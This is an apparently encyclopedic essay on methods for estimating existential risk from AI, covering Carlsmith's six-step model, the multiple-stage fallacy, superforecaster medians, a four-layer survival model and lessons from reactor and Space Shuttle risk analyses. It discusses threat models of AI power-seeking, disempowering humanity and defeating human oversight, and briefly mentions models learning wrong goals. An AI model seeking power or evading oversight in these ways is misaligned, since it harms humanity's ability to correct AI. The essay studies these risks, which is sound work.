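The note that raised the estimate to above 10% in May 2022 gives no new figures for the separate steps. Step 5 is one likely candidate for revision. In a reply printed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a critique by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, Carlsmith considered raising it because a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to full disempowerment than 40% implies. Doubling that figure alone to 80% would bring the total to 10%.

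### When the first step looks certain

A forecaster who is now sure that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%. The total becomes

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.079,

or about 8%. This is the original estimate conditional on step 1, and it is correct only if the forecaster has learned nothing else that bears on the later steps.

Evidence of fast progress usually affects the probabilities of the later steps. Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 covers every arrival date up to 2070, and it is not higher partly because fifty years is a long time for safety research. Suppose early arrival (before 2045) and late arrival are equally likely, and step 3 has a 50% chance after an early arrival and a 30% chance after a late one, which averages to Carlsmith's 40%. A forecaster who learns that the systems will come early should use 50% for step 3, and the total rises to about 10%.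 Steps 4 and 5 may change too, because rapid progress leaves less time between the first alarming failures and systems that nobody can stop. Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

Fast progress can also be reassuring, because if APS systems resemble existing ones, researchers will have had more relevant practice in controlling them. A forecaster who cut step 3 from 40% to 25% for this reason would get a total of 4.9%, slightly below Carlsmith's original figure. The 8% is therefore a starting point, and someone updating the estimate still has to reconsider every other number.

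### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky introduced the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost any event look improbable. Someone lists many stages on the way to the event, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a very small result.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for US president, gave each a 50% chance, and put his overall chance at 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, and he won it.

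A forecaster can make this mistake by judging each stage as it looks today instead of assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to have deep support or almost none. Candidates with deep support pass each stage 90% of the time, and the others pass 10% of the time. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of them gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage probably has deep support, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and it keeps rising towards 90%. The true chance of passing all six is

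0.5 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> = 0.27,

or 27%. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still tend to apply it too weakly. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's beliefs less than watching it happen.

People also avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, and the effect compounds when many stages are multiplied together. If each of ten stages has a 95% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 60%. If a cautious forecaster gives each stage 85% instead, the result is about 20%. For the combined chance to reach 90%, the stages would need to average about 99% each, and a forecaster who wrote down ten such figures would seem very overconfident.

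A third mistake is to treat an optional stage as a required one. If the outcome can happen in other ways, the product is only a lower bound on its probability. Carlsmith accepts that this is true of the six steps. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases.

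None of these mistakes lies in the multiplication. For any events A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub>, whether or not they are independent,

P(A<sub>1</sub> and … and A<sub>n</sub>) = P(A<sub>1</sub>) × P(A<sub>2</sub> | A<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(A<sub>n</sub> | A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n−1</sub>).

The probability that every step happens is the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps, by the definition of conditional probability. Anyone who thinks the product is too small therefore has to name a conditional probability that is too low or a route to catastrophe that the list leaves out, not just point out that the list is long.

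The Trump forecast is also weak evidence about how often people make this mistake. Yudkowsky chose it as an example when Trump was already the favourite, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

### Defences of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the estimate had avoided most of these mistakes. He had explained in a footnote that each probability assumed the earlier steps had gone well. He had listed only one path because he saw only one with a serious chance of success. Physically reviving the frozen body, for example, seemed to have less than a 0.1% chance. He also had not set out to reach a low number. He had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the final probability had passed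 a threshold he had set in advance.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to reason as if several surprising things had already happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. An early version of the model also had so many categories of "other" failure that they alone made failure 75% likely.

But Kaufman thinks the method is still better than guessing the total. It makes a forecaster think through what has to happen, and businesses use it all the time. An online shop might estimate what share of people who see an advertisement will click on it, what share of those will choose a product, and what share of those will pay. Kaufman reports that such estimates do much better than a single guess at the share who will buy.

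The comparison with sales supports the method only where there is data on the steps. A shop can count its customers at every stage and correct its figures within days, but nobody has counted how often a trillion dollars of AI damage leads to human disempowerment. Kaufman's request for more examples, including successes, is fair, because two disputed forecasts cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

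Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects the number of steps. He argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so six steps produce about 1.5% and three steps produce 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. In an appendix, Carlsmith had tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is a poor check, though, because Carlsmith already knew the first answer and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

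Soares's own figures show some of the predicted effect, dropping from 77% for the three-step version to 69% for the six-step one. Soares takes the drop as a sign of having partly fallen for the fallacy too, and thinks the true figure is higher than both.

Carlsmith answers that some arguments do need many things to be true. The chance that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and describing this in fewer steps would only hide why. A good list gives a separate step to each claim that a reasonable person could doubt on its own. On this view, any argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three claims: that advanced AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to make it safe. If a common factor links the steps, such as a generally incompetent response by governments, the forecaster can make it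 a premise with its own probability.

That is good advice, but it is harder to follow than it sounds because the forecaster must then estimate the risk both with and without the factor. Carlsmith also doubts that every pair of steps has such a link. For example, the technical difficulty of making AI safe seems to have little to do with how well governments respond.

### What the superforecasters' figures show

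Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, put Carlsmith's six steps to them. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters worked alone on the steps and on the overall probability. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group gave its final answers in May 2023. These are the medians:

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
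|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

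The group's forecasts don't show that multiplying the steps biases estimates in either direction. In 2022 the product of its medians was three times its overall estimate, but in 2023 the overall estimate was five times the product. Taken alone, the 2023 gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, because the separate steps produced a number that the forecasters themselves thought too low.

Gaps like these can appear even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people judge two steps:

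| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, but the median of the three products is 18%. Nobody has made a mistake.

A better test is to compare each person's overall estimate with the product of their six step estimates. Good Judgment's 2022 results allow this for 17 forecasters who gave a single number for every step and for the total. The two figures match or very nearly match for 13 of them. Three gave a higher overall estimate than their steps implied, and one gave a lower one. The biggest difference was for a forecaster whose steps multiply to about 0.4% but who put the overall probability at 15%.

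The 13 matches probably mean that most people calculated their overall estimate by multiplying the steps, in which case it can't be used to check them. Three of the four people whose overall estimate differed from the product gave a higher number, as we would expect from the fallacy, but four people are too few to settle anything. One survey question also described the fallacy and asked whether it had affected them, which may have prompted some to adjust their estimates. A cleaner experiment would ask one group only for the overall estimate and another only for the steps.

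The table is more informative about where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. In 2023 the superforecasters gave each of the first three steps a higher probability than Carlsmith did. The two are still close through step 4, where Carlsmith's figures imply a 14% chance of a trillion dollars of damage and the superforecasters' imply 10%. Almost all of the difference between their totals comes from the last two steps. With Carlsmith's figures for those two, the superforecasters' total would be 4%.

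Step 6, whether permanently losing power to AI would destroy most of what is good about humanity's future, is partly a question of values, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that. Step 5 is about events, and estimates for it range from the superforecasters' 5% to Soares's 95%. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a world that reaches step 4 has probably already lost. Soares also expects people to waste any warning they get, and thinks governments wasted the coronavirus pandemic as a warning about laboratory-made diseases. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly convincing but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. Carlsmith thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to worldwide bans on research.

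### Counting the steps to survival

Soares also objects that Carlsmith made catastrophe the outcome that needs many things to happen, when a forecaster could describe survival that way instead. In Soares's example, humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of making AI safe is fairly easy, and AI researchers take safety seriously and are competent at it. A forecaster who tries to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and therefore a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

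Soares uses those three numbers to show that a forecaster with the same moderate habits of judgment can arrive at a low risk or a high one, depending on which outcome is divided into steps. He does not endorse the numbers themselves. Carlsmith had also restated the six steps as six ways for humanity to avoid the catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares points out that this leaves the structure unchanged, because humanity is still safe if any one of the six things goes well. Giving each a 50% chance would therefore make safety 98% likely.

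Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might have less than 20 years and still succeed, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This is the same mistake of treating optional steps as required, but here it lowers the estimated chance of survival instead of catastrophe. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving even when at least one condition failed, the chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, instead of 22.5%.

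The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related argument by comparing the future to a strategy board game. Good players look for positions from which they are very likely to win, and Lifland thinks forecasters should ask how likely humanity is to reach such a position with AI. Getting past one dangerous system is not enough, because another developer may build the next. Carlsmith's steps make it easy to picture one particular system taking over and forget how many developers must all avoid disaster. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that disempowered humanity, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

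Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody will release such a system. But a forecast of whether humanity "wins" more broadly would also have to cover the misuse of obedient AI, disappointing futures without an obvious disaster, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that this would make the task harder.

Neither critic needed a different list of steps to reach a high number:

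| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |

Lifland and Carlsmith even agree on when APS systems will be feasible. The six-step form may lead people towards low totals, but they can still reach high ones with it. These three estimates differ mostly on how hard it will be to make AI safe and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

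### When a long list makes the risk too high

The habit of avoiding extreme probabilities can also inflate an estimate. Suppose a forecaster lists ten separate pathways to an AI catastrophe, each with a true probability of 0.2%. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 2%. Few people can tell 0.2% from 2% by intuition, and 2% already sounds cautious. With 2% for each pathway, the total becomes

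1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> = 0.18,

or 18%, about nine times too high. A list of twenty pathways judged in the same way would give 33%. This mistake is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, and it adds to the unpacking effect.

People may commit the reverse fallacy without doing any arithmetic. Calling the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, suggests that the total risk must be large. That is true only if some of the routes are reasonably likely or there are a great many of them. An eleventh route with a one-in-a-million chance barely changes the total risk, just as an eleventh step that is almost certain barely changes the probability of a chain.

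The same doubt applies to Soares's survival argument. If survival required ten things to go right and a cautious forecaster gave each an 85% chance, multiplying those chances would make survival seem only about 20% likely. The forecaster would need to ask whether all ten are necessary, and whether the later ones are more likely to go right if the first few do.

### Four layers of survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, build their estimate from the ways humanity could survive. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail:

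| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI can help to improve AI |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Every country and company would have to agree, although each gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and people may compete for resources, and people will try to control AI |
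| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that has destructive goals | Detection and shutdown must work almost perfectly for a very long time |

The stories act as layers of protection, and a catastrophe requires all four to fail. To find its probability, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They work through five imaginary forecasters. The table shows the chance each one gives to a layer's success if the layers above it have failed:

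| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist gives each layer a 50% chance of failing, so the risk is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. The pessimist gives each layer a 90% chance of failing, so the risk is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable because every layer faces difficulties, and they conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

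They support this figure with a shorter calculation. Suppose a forecaster gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, the forecaster must believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed more than 75% of the time.

These figures need adjusting before they can be compared with Carlsmith's. The paper covers the next few thousand years instead of stopping at 2070. It counts humanity as destroyed if people die out, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. An AI government that left people free in their private lives would not meet this definition.

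The long period also makes survival harder than the picture of four layers suggests. Humanity needs only one layer to work, but oversight would have to work every year. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that new AI abilities will sometimes outpace the existing safeguards, and that the risk from even brief dangerous periods will add up. Relying on a layer that has to keep working therefore requires many things to go right, as Soares's argument supposes.

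Two of the paper's calculations are wrong. One forecaster gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, from which the paper calculates a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75<sup>4</sup> is 0.316. The paper also says the strong optimist gives survival a chance 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three.

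The multiple-stage fallacy is a risk here too, because destruction still requires several things to happen. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right would, before any layer has failed, give each of the four a 50% chance of failing, as the moderate optimist does. But this person's overall risk estimate should be about 33%, the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, rather than the moderate optimist's 6%. This is because if the first layer fails, the pessimist is probably right, and the other layers are likely to fail as well. Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional probabilities, which would allow for this, but readers using their table have to work out how much each failure should change their minds.

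### A reply on alignment

In *Defending Alignment*, a reply in the same journal, Svarc argues that the paper gives no good reason for pessimism about the alignment layer. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to have goals that conflict with people's, partly because companies and governments will build them to serve some people over others. Svarc answers that countries already pursue long-term aims, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people, but this alone does not show that they will destroy humanity. To show that, someone would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders willing to use them.

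The paper also argues that an AI with almost any goal would want power, because power helps with most goals. Svarc accepts that this may give an AI some reason to seek power, but thinks it doesn't show how much power the AI would want. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. The argument requires the stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by seeking power even if this destroyed humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in the paper.

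Svarc is equally unconvinced by the evidence that current safety methods fail. The paper criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It cites a study of systems that learned the wrong goal despite correct feedback. In one case, a model asked a needless question before doing a sum. Many of the examples were designed to show the problem and, according to the study, reveal little about how common it is. The paper also cites a collection of alignment failures, but about half of them predate the method it criticises.

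These objections affect the total because the paper's 5% depends heavily on alignment. If the moderate optimist raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% and changed nothing else, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. In the shorter calculation, a 90% chance of alignment would reduce the risk to 2% even if oversight never worked. For the cultural plateau fan, a 90% chance of alignment would still leave a 6% risk, because that forecaster expects little help from the other layers.

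Svarc claims only that the paper has not shown a 90% chance of alignment succeeding to be unreasonable, and does not claim to have established that figure. The disagreement is partly about who has to supply the details. Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to explain how humanity will survive, while Svarc wants pessimists to explain how a conflict with AI would end in destruction. Svarc notes that the four survival stories could be turned into four "doom stories" by denying each one. The multiplication would be the same, but a reader who has to defend the failure of each layer may choose different numbers from one who has to defend its success.

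## Scenarios missing from the list

Adding up the pathways on a list gives the chance of a catastrophe that happens in one of those ways. The total risk has a second part:

P(catastrophe) = P(a listed pathway causes it) + P(only an unlisted pathway causes it).

A forecaster who leaves out unlisted scenarios has in effect set their probability to zero. Barrett and Baum's fault tree has boxes marked "other" to prevent this, but someone still has to put a number in them. A forecaster can study containment to estimate the chance that an AI escapes from it, but an "other" box gives them nothing specific to study. Nothing in a tree shows what the number for "other" should be, because it depends on how well the people who drew the tree understood the subject. Two trees could have the same branches and the same listed total of 3%, yet one might need 0.1% for "other" and the second 10%.

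People tend not to notice when scenarios are missing from a list, so their estimates will probably be too low. One way to check is to see how much earlier lists left out. Engineers, for example, have listed the ways complicated machines could fail and then run those machines for decades, so their lists can be compared with the failures that occurred.

### Nuclear reactors

The best-known list of this kind is in the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people, who spent three years screening thousands of possible accidents at nuclear power stations. They estimated the probability of each accident they found that could melt a reactor's core. They combined these estimates and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but said this could be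 off by a factor of five in either direction.

Counting past accidents could not have produced such a precise figure. Commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been one melt per 87 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no melt in that time would have been one in ten.

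Rasmussen's team admitted there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely they had missed one that would change the total much. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked an outside panel to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged the method sound but the range of error "greatly understated". The panel could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The list left out some dangers, but it also did not account for operators reducing the danger by improvising, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

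The panel considered a complete list impossible in the mathematical sense. An analyst can at most show that the missing accidents add little to the total risk. Some members thought unlisted accidents would at most multiply that total by a small factor, because several hundred reactor-years had produced hardly any sign of one. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Six months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

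Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the 1975 figure with the later record. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The first three rows below are their counts, and the last two apply other plausible rules to the same record:

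| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| The early period only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Only accidents from known risks (Fukushima) | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |
| Each melted reactor (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times |
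| Without Chernobyl, a type of reactor the 1975 study did not cover | 2 | Just under 15,000 | About 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 times |

Benjamin and colleagues leave Three Mile Island out of the third row because the control room had inadequate instruments, a problem the 1975 analysis had not included. They leave out Chernobyl because the operators took harmful actions of a kind that analysts did not yet model. The remaining rate is close to the 1975 figure, which suggests that Rasmussen's team gave the accidents on their list roughly the right total probability. But an estimate of how often reactors melt has to include unlisted accidents too, and by this classification two of the three accidents were unlisted.

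The second row probably exaggerates the early risk, because the period ends soon after an accident. Luck also matters with so few events. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, three or more would happen in 15,000 reactor-years about 4% of the time. If it were one per 4,000, the top of the range in Rasmussen's study, they would happen 72% of the time. The record therefore suggests that the list's total was too low, but the true rate may still be within the study's range.

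Near misses provide more cases to count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 report for which the NRC screened 19,400 event reports from US plants between 1969 and 1979. The NRC identified 169 events that could have been the start of a serious accident and considered 52 significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Near misses can reveal pathways that nobody had listed, although analysts still have to judge how close each one came to disaster.

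### The Space Shuttle

Before 1986, NASA officials regularly put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 flights, according to The New York Times (2005). Engineers thought it was about 1 in 100, collectSPACE reports. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million under the officials' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

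The officials' figure is weak evidence against listing scenarios, because it wasn't based on a thorough list. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe only limited attempts to calculate the risk before 1986. One gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another gave 1 in 35.

NASA later used 30 years of experience to recalculate the Shuttle's risk at important points in the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed analysis would have found without the lessons of the two accidents. They replaced Hamlin's early probabilities of a booster failure and of debris damage with the much lower ones for the improved Shuttle. For the period just before the *Challenger* accident, Hamlin's hindsight estimate was about five times theirs.

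Both Shuttle accidents resulted from unexpected interactions between parts. On *Challenger*, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster and damaged the fuel tank. On *Columbia*, foam from the tank punctured a wing. Tests of the separate parts would probably not have revealed either danger. But engineers had warned NASA about the booster seals. A list can include the right scenario and still give a total risk that is much too low if nobody takes that scenario seriously enough.

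The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told a reporter that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. There may have been no way to know the causes, but a forecaster could have estimated the risk much more accurately than officials did without knowing them. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. Even the Shuttle's perfect record of 24 flights implied a higher risk than the official estimate, since the Jeffreys prior gives a 2% chance of losing the next flight.

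But a short record can't show the risk precisely. If each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, there would still be an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The risk also changed over time. Hamlin found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then fell in steps after the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues report that a new way of applying the tank's foam raised the total risk by about 80%. The overall rate of 1 in 68 is an average over several versions of the Shuttle, and the risk on the first flight was more than five times as high.

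*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the *Challenger* engineers, and notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. It concludes that the two cases differ only in degree. But that difference is large, because nearly 2,900 rocket flights are a much closer match for the Shuttle than any past events are for superhuman AI.

### Choosing a number for "other"

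Benjamin and colleagues used these records, and those of several rockets, to suggest how much analysts should add for risks they have missed or underrated. For the rockets, they inferred the size of those risks from how quickly failures became rarer as engineers fixed unexpected faults:

| System | Early risk from all causes, as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket, based on an earlier rocket | About 1 |
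| Atlas rocket | 3 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | 5 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 |

For a new system built with familiar technology and with safety as the top priority, they recommend adding an allowance about equal to the known risk. For new technology built under extreme time pressure, where safety ranks well below schedule or budget, the allowance can be up to nine times the known risk.

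Someone who thinks the second description fits AI development could multiply a listed risk of 0.1% by ten to get a total of 1%. This can work only for small risks, since multiplying 20% by ten gives an impossible 200%. The multiples also come mostly from spaceflight, where engineers could study each disaster and fix its cause before the next flight, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who applies these multiples to AI is again choosing a reference class, this time of scenario lists instead of disasters.

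### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A forecaster can list every pathway and still make a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

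P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the figure in the analysis, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Extra work that cut the one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

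Estimating a 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws also occur when experts know the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

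A longer argument has more places for an error. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument was flawed because it had not allowed for the fact that people can only look back on a past they survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument may be small.

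The risk if the analysis is flawed is the hardest probability to estimate, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were 0.01% in the first example instead of 1%, the total would be two in a million instead of one in ten thousand. To estimate it, a forecaster has to ask what they would believe without the analysis, and a base rate may be the best answer available.

For AI, the correction matters most for very low or very high estimates. Suppose a model gives a 0.12% risk, the sceptical group's figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. With a 10% chance that the model is seriously flawed and a 5% risk if it is, the total rises to about 0.6%. If a model instead gives a 95% risk, with a 20% chance that it is seriously flawed and a 10% risk if it is, the total falls to 78%. But forecasters who give an overall judgement may already have allowed for their own mistakes, in which case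 they should not apply the correction again.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that worries about acting on tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

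A second argument can reduce the chance of being misled, but, like a second safeguard, it helps much less if it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Two lists of AI scenarios may have the same gaps, because people who have read the same books and papers are likely to miss the same things.

### Ruling out extinction one method at a time

A list can also make a catastrophe look impossible. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (Bostock, 2025) describes a mistake called "exhaustive free association", in which someone rules out every possibility they can think of and concludes that there are no others. Bostock says that a group of superforecasters considered whether AI could kill everyone with a pandemic, a nuclear war or chemical weapons, decided that none of these would work, and put the chance of extinction at less than 1%. According to Bostock, they missed other routes,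 such as an AI that takes over the world's supply chains and heats the atmosphere to 150 °C as a by-product of its industry.

Bostock accepts that listing works well for familiar tasks, such as planning a party, and when someone can prove that the list is complete. A mathematician might show that a problem has exactly 523 cases and then check them all. Nobody has done anything similar for the ways AI could cause extinction.

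One of the tournament's participants replied that most of the superforecasters had reasoned differently, asking how AI could become different enough from ordinary technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war. Mostly they had found no way for it to become that powerful, so they saw no need to examine particular methods of killing people. The participant called this "proof by failure of imagination". If this account is right, adding Bostock's scenario of an overheated atmosphere to the list would have changed little, because an AI would need enormous power before it could heat the atmosphere. The forecasters may instead have missed a way for AI to gain power.

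Another commenter asked what else a person should do after searching for examples and finding none. A failed search is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% belief that AI has some workable route to extinction. If a search would find such a route 60% of the time when one exists, failing to find it lowers the belief to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.043,

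or about 4%. If the search would succeed only 10% of the time, the belief falls only to 9%. Bostock's complaint is strongest against people who treat the second kind of search as if it were the first.

The comments also suggest that such searches fail when an opponent is looking for whatever the searcher missed. If a building has ten equally vulnerable doors and a guard locks nine of them, this removes 90% of the risk from a storm that hits one door at random, but almost none of the risk from a burglar who will try every door. Reactor faults are like the storm. An AI that wanted to cause harm would be more like the burglar, so the share of routes that people have blocked could greatly overstate their safety. This applies only if the AI has such an aim and can find the remaining route, which a forecaster has to estimate separately.

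A more systematic list may also help. One commenter proposed listing what people need to stay alive, such as farmland, clean water and a tolerable climate, and asking whether AI could take each away. Unlike a list of past kinds of disaster, which contains only things that humanity has survived, this list would also cover unfamiliar disasters, though it would not show how likely AI is to cause them.

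### Catastrophe without a takeover

Some pathways are missing because they do not fit the tree's structure. Barrett and Baum's tree requires one superintelligent AI to gain enough power to dominate the world. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls sudden catastrophes of this kind "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

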